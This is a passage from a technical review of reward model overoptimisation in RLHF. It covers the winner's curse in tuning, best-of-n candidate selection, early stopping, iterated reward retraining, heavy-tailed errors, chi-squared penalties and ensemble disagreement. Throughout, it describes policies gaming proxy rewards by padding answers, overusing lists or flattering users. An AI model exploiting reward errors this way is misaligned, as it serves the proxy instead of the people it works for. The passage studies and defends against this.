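Suppose $m$ settings are equally good, and the developer measures each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest measurement exceeds the truth on average by

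$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,m\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The integral is 0.85 for three settings and 1.87 for 20. If the noise is 0.1, the best of 20 equal settings therefore looks about 0.19 better than it is.

The effect is smaller when some settings really are better, but it shrinks slowly. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper gives figures for three options. When the true values are one standard deviation of the noise apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as first published. When they are two standard deviations apart, it is still 0.21, even though the option with the highest estimate is the best one 92% of the time.

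Wang and colleagues' best method beat ordinary GRPO by 0.16. If none of the 20 settings were really better than GRPO, noise of about 0.09 in each measurement would be enough to give the best one a lead that large. This is an extreme case, since the settings probably did differ. The reported curves also average five seeds and seem to come from runs made after the search, which would remove some of the luck. But the prompts and evaluator stayed the same, so the 0.16 is more likely to be too high than too low.

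Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate toward the value expected before measurement. If the true values of 20 settings vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the noise is also 0.1, the setting that scores highest will measure about 0.26 above average but really be about 0.13 above it, so half of the apparent gain from tuning is luck. A simpler remedy is to measure the chosen setting again on new prompts with new labels.

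The curse can also affect which budget the developer chooses. Suppose ten strict budgets and ten loose ones are equally good, but training is less stable under the loose ones, so their measurements have noise of 0.2 instead of 0.05. On average, the best-looking loose budget will seem 0.31 better than it is, and the best-looking strict one only 0.08. The developer will usually choose a loose budget, even if the judge is unbiased. Repeating the runs with several seeds reduces this problem, but collecting more labels on a single run doesn't.

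### Choosing the number of candidates with true scores

Outside evidence is easiest to use when the policy doesn't change. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose HedgeTune, which sets the number of candidates in best-of-n sampling and similar methods. The developer samples responses from the reference policy and scores each with both the proxy and a trusted evaluator. The algorithm then replaces each proxy score with its percentile $u$, from 0 to 1. The highest of $n$ random percentiles has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the expected true reward is

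$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

where $r^*(u)$ is the true reward at percentile $u$. HedgeTune looks for the $n$ at which the derivative is zero:

$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

In the padded-answer example, brief answers fill the percentiles up to 0.69, thorough answers fill those from 0.69 to 0.99, and padded answers fill the rest. The expected true reward is $2(0.99^n)-0.69^n$, which peaks at $n\approx8.1$. HedgeTune would round this to 8, which gives a true reward of 1.79.

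One labelled sample is enough to evaluate every $n$, because all the candidates come from the reference policy. In training, each new $\beta$ produces a new policy, whose responses a developer would normally need to label.

The same approach works for soft best-of-n, which chooses among $n$ candidates at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{\eta\hat r}$. At the best $\eta$, the covariance between true reward and proxy percentile is zero, much like the condition for the best KL coefficient. Khalaf and colleagues also introduce best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random. When proxy scores are spread evenly over their range, it comes within 0.007 nats of the optimal KL-regularised policy with the same proxy reward. A developer could therefore use it to preview different KL coefficients without training a policy for each. The preview would be less accurate for the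 padded-answer scores, which are far from evenly spread.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested their method on 60,000 responses to one prompt, with a proxy they made wrong only at the top of its range. Even when the proxy was wrong on just the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\eta$ got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 candidates onward. They then tested trained proxies on Coste and colleagues' data, which had 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The tuned methods reached the peak of the gold curve and avoided the decline after it. Where a proxy's scores conflicted with the gold evaluator's from the start, the reference policy was the best choice.

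HedgeTune depends heavily on whether the labelled sample contains the harmful responses. If the sample included no padded answers, true reward would appear to keep rising with $n$, and HedgeTune would set no limit. Unlike conformal policy control, HedgeTune does not account for bad answers missing from the sample.

Developers should also plot the whole curve instead of relying on the first zero of the derivative. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that any bounded true reward has at most one peak or trough in $n$, but this is too general. Suppose that, in order of rising proxy score, the first 50% of responses are worth 1, the next 40% are worth 0, the next 9.9% are worth 2 and the last 0.1% are worth 0. True reward falls from 0.70 at $n=1$ to 0.63 at $n=2$, rises to 1.89 near $n=45$, and then falls again. An algorithm that stopped at the first zero would choose almost the worst value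 in that range. The theorem does hold when responses get steadily better with proxy score up to some point and steadily worse after it, which may be the usual case.

### Stopping when an outside score falls

During training, the simplest outside evidence is a regular evaluation that does not use the reward model. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping a run when its evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. One of their aims is to free processors on a shared computing platform, so they treat the rule as a detector that should stop overoptimising runs and leave healthy ones alone.

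When 80% of jobs used RLHF, EvalStop caught 99.3% of the overoptimising runs, and 98.3% of the runs it halted were overoptimising. Its false-alarm rate was 1.5%. A rule that halted runs when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the overoptimising runs, with a false-alarm rate of 24.7%.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues simulated all of these runs, generating the training curves from formulas. In 60% of RLHF runs, the curve peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the rest, it rose to the end apart from noise. They say the main missing validation is testing on real training records. The false-alarm rate also includes other kinds of fine-tuning job, which were unlikely to trigger the rule. A rule that halted every RLHF run had a false-alarm rate of 64.5%, so healthy RLHF runs made up about that share of the jobs that should have continued. EvalStop's false-alarm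 rate among healthy RLHF runs alone was therefore about 2.3%.

Its accuracy depended on how precise the evaluations were.

| Noise in each evaluation (standard deviation) | Halted runs that were overoptimising | Overoptimising runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

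The simulated noise was independent between evaluations. Real evaluations often reuse the same questions, so their errors may be correlated, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues expect this to cause more false alarms.

The number of falls to wait for is also a setting that someone has to choose. Out of 200 jobs, the rule halted 127 when set to wait for one fall, 93 for two, 57 for three and 2 for four. Less frequent evaluation reduced the share of planned computation saved, from 24% when evaluating every 5% of the way through training to 10% at every 15% and less than 1% at every 30%. If a run peaks at 65% and is evaluated every 15%, two falls can't be detected until it is 90% complete. Keeping the best checkpoint still protects the final policy, but that checkpoint's score is again the highest of several noisy measurements.

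### Retraining the reward model on fresh labels

Developers can also use outside evidence to correct the reward model. In iterated RLHF, they collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts in place of human annotators.

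The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below where it started and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, while in the fourth it stayed positive. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked best, which could partly reflect having four times as much data. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts also did much better than those from the first round, so it matters which policy's responses the labels cover, too.

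Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, the best distance and the peak reward would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, which seems too optimistic given these results.

Results also depended on where each round started, and restarting from the reference policy was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A reward model with better labels did not fix a policy that had already overoptimised, so an early mistake in the budget can do lasting harm even if developers plan to collect more labels later.

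The developer can also use fresh comparisons to measure the old reward model's error, without collecting extra labels, by testing the model on them before adding them to the training data. Once the new reward model has trained on those comparisons, they no longer provide independent evidence about it.

### How many labels a choice takes

Suppose annotators compare responses from two policies trained with different budgets, using a new prompt each time. If the policies are equally good, each wins 50% of the time. To detect a true win rate of $p$ with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the developer needs about

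$$n=\frac{\big(1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

comparisons.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 800 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Small evaluations can therefore detect only large differences. AdvPO's summary evaluation used 100 Reddit posts. With 100 comparisons, a policy needs a true win rate of about 64% to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

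Avoiding a bad budget takes far fewer comparisons than finding the best one. If annotators' choices in the padded-answer example follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards, the policy trained at $\beta=1.5$ would beat the one trained at $\beta=0.5$ about 63% of the time, which takes about 120 comparisons to detect. It would beat the policy trained at $\beta=1$ only 50.2% of the time, which would take roughly 400,000 comparisons to detect. But those two policies differ in true reward by only 0.02, so the developer loses little by not knowing which is better.

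These calculations assume that the annotators don't share the original annotators' biases. Some of the labels should therefore come from a different kind of source, such as experts with time to check the answers or tasks with verifiable results.

### When labels are scarce

A good argument for using KL penalties and ensembles is that most developers can't afford thousands of new judgements for every model, and a rough safeguard is better than none. An uncertainty penalty can help without a precise coefficient, provided the uncertainty estimate is high for the bad responses. Labelling a few dozen of the most uncertain responses might be enough to check that.

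Developers can also use methods that need no labels, such as measuring disagreement or distance, to have annotators label the responses most likely to be wrong, which random sampling might miss. But they still need labels on a random sample of the policy's responses to estimate its average reward.

Default coefficients may also work reasonably well without new labels. Developers usually chose them by using human or gold scores to compare policies, so the defaults are based on outside evidence from another project. How far to trust them depends on how similar the two projects are.

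A developer who can afford some labels should divide the prompts into three groups before training.

| Data | Use | Not to be used for |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting prompts | Training the reward model and any ensemble or detector | Choosing the budget |
| Tuning prompts | Comparing budgets, checkpoints and thresholds | Training the reward model or reporting the result |
| Final prompts | Measuring the chosen policy once | Any earlier decision |

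Splitting the data by prompt keeps all responses to the same prompt in one group. The judge used for tuning should not have been trained on the comparisons used to fit the reward model, and its ratings should agree with people's on responses from both the trained policies and the reference policy.

The developer can space the budgets widely because, under Gao and colleagues' formula for RL, a run that stops at half or twice the best KL still achieves at least 92% of the possible gain. Five KL targets, each four times the last, would include one within a factor of two of the best KL, wherever the best lies in a thousandfold range. Comparing each of the five policies with a common baseline 800 times would take 4,000 comparisons, and a final test would take another 800. The total of 4,800 is about a quarter of the 20,000 pairs that Wang and colleagues used to train their proxy. Repeating each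 run with a second seed would take more compute but no more comparisons, since the developer could split the same number between the two runs.

The developer should report the final score, even if it is disappointing, and the number of settings tried. If the developer tunes again after a poor result, the final prompts have become tuning prompts, and the next policy needs a new set for its final test.

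## Whether drift and disagreement track real reward error

Drift from the reference policy and disagreement within an ensemble can both be measured without labels. Either can replace labels only if it is high where the reward model is wrong and low where it is right.

### Large errors at a small distance

A policy can have a very large reward error even when it has drifted very little from the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this for heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ falls more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. If errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any proxy reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that limit. If the true reward is light-tailed, any gain in true reward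 over the reference policy shrinks to zero as the KL limit does.

The proof takes the responses that score above $t$, raises their total probability to $c/t$, and scales down the rest. Since each of these responses scores at least $t$, this adds about $c$ or more to the proxy reward. If the original probability was $q(t)$, the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{q(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, $-\log q(t)$ grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the whole expression goes to zero as $t$ grows.

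For example, suppose the reward model gives one kind of response a score of $t$ although its quality is only average, and gives the other responses an average score of zero. The reference policy produces the first kind with probability $1/t^3$. The table shows the effect of raising that probability to $10/t$.

| Score, t | Original share | New share | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
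| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 10 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 10 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | one in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 10 | 0.0024 |

If the original share were the light-tailed $e^{-t}$, the same gain would require nearly 10 nats in every row. With heavy-tailed scores, the ordinary RLHF objective has no best policy at any $\beta$, because the normalising sum $Z$ is infinite. The Donsker-Varadhan bound on the average error can become infinite for the same reason.

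The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed KL penalty coefficient, KL and proxy reward would more likely grow together. They worry more about a hard limit on KL, because the policy could then keep raising its proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme. In the last row of the table, 99.99% of responses are as good as before, so at a very small KL the likely result is a wasted training run rather than a harmful policy.

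### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

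Sampling can't reveal much about exploits as rare as one in a billion, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is strong evidence that no such sequence gives a large reward gain at low KL divergence, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

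These tests measured scores, but the theory is about errors. Light-tailed scores still suggest light-tailed errors, because a heavy tail in the error would normally show up in the score. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they had to create heavy tails artificially for their main experiments.

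Drift can be an unreliable signal even when reward errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit if true reward has no upper bound and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that true reward fell, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are related. They give an example in which the errors are normally distributed with mean zero but occur only in responses of middling quality. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then favors middling responses with large errors. In the padded-answer example, too, the largest error is only 4, but it does harm because it belongs to a bad response.

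### Chi-squared divergence

One remedy is to measure drift differently. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]-1$$

Chi-squared divergence squares the probability ratio, whereas KL divergence takes its logarithm. Suppose training raises a rare response from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold increase. The KL divergence is 0.036 nats, about the same as if training raised a common response from 30% to 43%. The chi-squared divergence is 0.98 for the rare response and 0.08 for the common one.

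Chi-squared also has a direct link to reward error, since the factor $C$ in Tang and colleagues' bound equals $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. For the proxy's overestimate $e$ of a response's reward, a closely related bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e]\ \le\ \mathrm{sd}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(e)\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

If the proxy overrates the rare response by 100 and makes no other errors, the standard deviation is 1, and both sides of the bound equal 0.99. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue for this reason in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that chi-squared measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the reference policy to a new one. In the heavy-tailed table, chi-squared rises from about 10,000 to 10 million as KL falls toward zero. The bound requires errors with finite variance, so it would not cover a tail as heavy as $1/t^{1.5}$.

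Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the link into a rule for the coefficient. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's responses, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the proxy's scores there. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

and prove that whenever this exceeds the reference policy's proxy reward, the true reward has improved too. In the padded-answer example, $r=0.69$ and the coefficient is 0.38. The resulting policy gives the thorough answer 88% of the time and the padded one 12%, for a true reward of 1.76. The KL-regularised policy at $\beta=1$ also pads 12% of its answers, but it still gives the brief answer 40% of the time and earns only 1.36.

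Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, maximise the worst-case reward over all reward functions that have correlation $r$ with the proxy. They replace $\chi^2$ in the penalty with $\chi^2-g^2$, where $g$ is the gain in proxy reward measured in standard deviations, and weight the proxy reward by $r$. In the example, this lowers the padded share to 9% and raises the true reward to 1.82. Across five test environments, their method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues'.

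Both methods need the correlation $r$, which is estimated from true rewards, and the estimate depends on rare responses. If the labelled sample contained no padded answers, the correlation would be exactly 1, the coefficient would be zero, and the policy would pad every answer. A correlation under the reference policy also doesn't constrain the rewards of responses that policy never gives. Liu and colleagues note that an adversary could make those rewards arbitrarily low.

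Huang and colleagues modify direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. They add the probability ratio to its logarithm in the loss, which amounts to penalising chi-squared and KL together. If rewards span a range $R$, this limits the probability ratio to about $1+R/\beta$, while a KL penalty alone allows $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R=4$ and $\beta=0.5$, those limits are 9 and nearly 3,000. Huang and colleagues also prove that the amount of data needed to compete with a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, whereas for the unmodified method it can depend on the worst-covered policy available.

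Huang and colleagues' default $\beta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, so, like other rules based on sample size, it does not account for biases that annotators share. A better $\beta$ exists in theory, but they say it is unclear how to find it from data.

### How much the change of divergence helps in practice

In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward over five seeds was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 for training without a penalty. The 0.13 difference between the penalties is smaller than KL's spread of 0.27 between seeds, and nearly all the benefit came from having some penalty. Chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of coefficients, which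 may matter more to a developer who can't tune precisely.

Zhang and colleagues tested a family of stricter measures, the Rényi divergences. Order 1 is KL, and order 2 is $\log(1+\chi^2)$. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy and used a stronger reward model as the gold evaluator. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10, keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, but at a power of 8 a score of 2 becomes 256. Under KL, the gold score rose and then collapsed, while at orders 2 to 10 it typically rose and levelled off. They report a similar benefit when the extreme scores came from token sequences that exploit the reward model.

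The comparison is less decisive than it looks because every run used a coefficient of 1. A Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the same coefficient imposes a stronger penalty at higher orders. A larger KL coefficient might also have prevented some of the collapse. Theory still gives some reason to prefer the stricter measures when extreme errors are possible. In the padded-answer example, raising the padded answer's score from 4 to 12 raised its share from 5.5% to 92% under a fixed KL coefficient. With a fixed $\chi^2$ coefficient set to give the same initial share of 5.5%, the share would rise only to 19%.

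### Similar drift, different outcomes

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) provides evidence that the same KL can be safe for one model and harmful for another. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses and does not refer to the starting model. They measured drift without penalising it.

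| Policy | KL during entropy-regularised training | Outcome at the low learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Grew roughly linearly | Steady training |
| Pythia 2.8B | Reached similar values | Severe overoptimisation |
| Pythia 6.9B | Grew roughly linearly | Steady training |

The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised at all six entropy coefficients and never beat its starting point, although its learning rates were a tenth or less of the rates that worked with a KL penalty. The smallest model trained just as well with the entropy bonus set to zero, so the bonus did not keep its training steady. At a higher learning rate, all three models overoptimised.

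If KL measured reward error on a common scale, similar KL values should have meant similarly severe problems. A developer who found a safe KL for the smallest model and used it for the middle one would have ended up with a worse policy than before training. Oddly, though, only the middle model failed, and Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, so some of the pattern may be chance.

Çağatan and Akgün's results give developers a better reason to use a KL penalty than to treat KL as a measure of reward error. With a KL penalty, training stayed stable at higher learning rates. When a policy drifts, the penalty grows and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus gives more reward to responses the policy has made less likely. They also report that they could not reproduce Huang and colleagues' results with chi-squared regularisation, which is another reason to treat its practical advantage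 as unproven.

### Ensembles that agree on a wrong score

Disagreement has been tested more directly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked whether ensemble members differ enough to expose each other's errors. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 models from scratch that differed only in random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

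All 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of around one percentage point or less. Yet two models with different pretraining chose a different best response from the same 16 more than half the time. As RLHF went on, the models agreed less about how to rank the policy's responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Disagreement therefore increases as the policy drifts, but held-out accuracy does not reveal that drift.

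The more diverse ensembles worked better. With the largest reward models and best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by a pretraining ensemble beat the reference policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single model. The gold evaluator used for these figures was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. Evaluating the RLHF policies with a separate language model instead revealed more overoptimisation.

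Even in the pretraining ensembles, members shared some exploitable errors. When the goal was a helpful assistant, about 50% of answers ended up formatted as lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case the ensemble's members rewarded the same change, so their disagreement gave little protection. Coste and colleagues reported more optimistic results, but they used labels generated by a reward model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements.

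### Why the errors are shared

Suppose each of $k$ reward models has an error with variance $v$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The expected variance among their scores is $v(1-\rho)$, while the error of their average has variance

$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

For five models with $v=4$, this gives the following.

| Correlation between errors | Typical disagreement | Typical error of the average |
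|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 |

Disagreement between the models falls as the real error rises. Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help much, since with a correlation of 0.9 between their errors, even an infinite ensemble would have a typical error of 1.90.

Annotators' biases make the reward models' errors more correlated because every model in the ensemble learns those biases from the same comparisons. More data makes the models agree more closely, so the ensemble appears most certain when its models have learned the bias most thoroughly.

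Gaps in the data can have the same effect without any bias. Suppose each of the first three sentences of a summary adds 0.5 to its value, and later sentences add nothing. Annotators have compared only summaries of one to three sentences, and five reward models estimate that each sentence adds 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. All five are nearly right on the data. For a summary of ten sentences, their scores range from 4.8 to 5.2, but the true value is 1.5. The models differ by at most 0.4, and all are wrong by more than 3. Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation, citing earlier work in which ensembles were uncertain near the boundary between two classes but too confident far from the training data.

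### Tests on newer reward models

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) compared ensembles with a single reward model built by merging eight specialised parts. On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, they trained four reward models with different seeds and combined them by the mean, the minimum and the variance rule. They also tested weight averaging, which merges several reward models into one. The merged models with four or six active parts generally led to higher gold scores than the ensembles or weight averaging, but their scores also peaked and then fell. Fu and Xue warn that ensembles and weight averaging can both fail when the reward models they combine share biases.

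This agrees with the 2023 finding that ensembles reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it. Ono and colleagues' 2026 results also agree, since an ensemble helped on one benchmark and hurt on another. But neither study shows whether disagreement is higher where error is higher. Fu and Xue's gold evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, so it would share any annotator bias. Their reward models were also weak. On a separate helpfulness test, the ensembles picked the preferred response only about 55% of the time.

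Larger reward models might share fewer errors because they generalise better, or they might share more because they were trained on much the same text and fit the same annotators more closely. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the gap between models with different pretraining did not disappear with size, but their largest ensemble members had 3 billion parameters. Neither 2026 study repeats their comparison of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds on much larger models, so how far the finding applies to models of that size is uncertain.

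### Repairing and combining the signals

Defenders of drift and disagreement can reply that the two signals can be used together. Drift can catch an unusual response that every reward model overrates, and disagreement can catch a doubtful response close to the reference policy. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles improved the trade-off between reward and KL, so the two signals complement each other.

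Combining drift and disagreement still misses errors that the ensemble members share and that a policy can exploit without moving far from the reference policy. If the reference policy had used lists 8% of the time, as the answers in the preference data did, raising that to 50% would require only 0.61 nats of KL divergence, a tenth of the 6 nats that Ziegler and colleagues once used as a target. The ensemble also gave the lists high rewards. Switching to chi-squared divergence doesn't help much here, because it penalizes increases in rare responses heavily but increases in common ones fairly lightly. A policy that flatters users 60% of the time instead of 30% has a chi-squared divergence of only 0.43.

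More diverse ensembles have a better chance of exposing shared errors if they have the right kind of diversity. Different pretraining seeds change what a model learned before it saw any comparisons, but the annotators' preferences stay the same. Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of ensemble on factual summaries, probably because every model could learn to favour short ones. Training some members on labels from different people would add more useful diversity. If three models scored the padded answer at 4 and two trained on experts' labels scored it at 0, the variance rule with $\lambda=0.5$ would cut its score from 2.4 to 0.48. The improvement would come from the experts' labels, which are outside evidence.

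A developer can also limit extreme errors by capping the reward model's scores. Kwa and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't apply when the reward is bounded. In the padded-answer example, capping every score at 2 would keep padded answers to about 3% of responses at any $\beta$. But the developer has to know the right cap, and a cap does harm where real outcomes have heavy tails, as trading profits do. When the plausible rewards have heavy tails, Hahami and colleagues suggest penalties based on the lower quantiles. They also suggest training reward models on graded confidence instead of only the winner, since a 51% preference and a 99% preference otherwise become the same label. Both ideas could improve an uncertainty estimate, but they wouldn't reveal an error shared by every plausible reward function.

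### Measuring the signal against the error

The most useful test would measure how strongly drift and disagreement each correlate with actual reward error on responses from optimised policies. Researchers would sample responses from several trained policies, get trusted scores from people or methods that don't share the proxy's biases, and put both sets of scores on a common scale. They would then subtract the trusted score from the proxy's score to find how much the proxy overestimated each response.

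Researchers testing whether drift and disagreement track reward error should calculate the correlation within each policy. Drift, disagreement and error all tend to grow during training, so pooling early and late policies could make any signal look good. Existing studies come close to this test but don't quite do it. Pan and colleagues compared uncertainty with error, but on responses similar to their calibration data. Miao and colleagues showed that recognised exploits were outliers, but their result doesn't cover exploits that nobody recognised.

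At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, the log-ratio that measures a response's drift is $\hat r/\beta-\log Z$, so on any one prompt it ranks responses exactly as the proxy does. In the padded-answer example at $\beta=0.5$, the log-ratio has a 0.97 correlation with the error, but the log-ratios would be the same if the padded answer deserved its score of 4. Researchers should therefore also check whether a signal predicts error among responses with similar proxy scores.

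About 1,000 scored responses would be enough to estimate a weak correlation to within roughly 0.06. Noise in the trusted scores would make a signal seem to track reward error less closely than it does, so some responses should get more than one rating.

Researchers could use the same data to choose the penalty coefficient $\lambda$. If overestimates have a standard deviation of 2, disagreement has a standard deviation of 0.5 and their correlation is 0.8, the penalty removes the most error variance, 64%, at $\lambda=0.8\times2/0.5=3.2$. At a correlation of 0.3, the best $\lambda$ is 1.2 and removes only 9%. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement after training with the penalty, because the new policy will produce more responses whose errors the signal missed.

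## What too much distrust costs

A budget that is too strict holds back responses that deserve their high scores. In the padded-answer example, $\beta=10$ raises the true reward from 1.29 to only 1.31, when 1.38 was achievable. If users really did value the padded answer at 4, even $\beta=1.33$ would miss most of the possible gain. Conformal caution causes a similar shortfall, which more data doesn't remove. Researchers disagree about how large these losses are in practice and whether the KL penalty causes them.

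### The regret benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested their growing radius as part of the broadest recent comparison of cautious methods. The policy had half a billion parameters and the proxy had 184 million. The proxy agreed with the gold evaluator, a larger reward model, on 85.7% of response pairs. No method used a KL penalty. The table shows how much each method's highest gold score exceeded the starting policy's, from runs with five seeds.

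| Method | Peak gold gain | Proxy gain at that point | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-robust, soft bonus, growing radius | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret-robust, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, variance rule | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM penalty | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
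| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Only one of the protective methods beat GRPO and PPO, which had no protection. Optimising worst-case value produced a gain 38% smaller than GRPO's, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that this method is too pessimistic.

The result for worst-case value depends heavily on the radius, which was apparently 40 for a group of 16 responses. At that radius, the exact solution gives all 16 the same probability unless the lowest score is more than 2.5 below the average. That is very cautious for a run in which the proxy reward rose by about 2.5 in total. At a radius of zero the method is GRPO, so with a well-tuned radius it should have done about as well as GRPO or better. Wang and colleagues describe a search over settings for their own method but not for this one.

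Caution probably explains little of the ensembles' low scores. Their five members were small language encoders trained on the proxy's 20,000 pairs, whereas the proxy started as a working reward model. Training on the ensemble's mean, without an uncertainty penalty, still reached only 0.94. Adding the penalty raised the peak to 1.00, so distrust helped slightly when the reward models were the same.

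Reporting the peak also favours methods with little protection. GRPO's 1.27 comes from stopping the run at the best of about 60 checkpoints, as judged by the gold evaluator, which in effect set a distrust budget for GRPO too. A policy that collapsed just after its peak would get the same score as one that stayed there, so the table shows the gains that caution gives up but not the later losses it prevents.

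The evaluator is a model, and tuning probably inflated the lead of 0.16 over GRPO. The benchmark has no run with a KL penalty, so it doesn't measure how much such a penalty reduces performance. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a proxy that agreed with the evaluator on only 73.6% of pairs, and the methods' gold curves separated more sharply. At 95.2% agreement, even the curve for worst-case value was close to the rest. This is a little surprising, since excess caution should do the most harm when the proxy is nearly right.

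### A pessimistic reward model in place of the KL penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that developers should put all the caution into the reward model and then optimise against it freely. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts from an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to minimise

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\big)+w\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

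The term in brackets is the difference between the reward model $r$'s scores for the highest-scoring of $n$ sampled responses and its scores for ordinary reference responses. $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the average error in predicting the annotators' choices, and $w$ is its weight.

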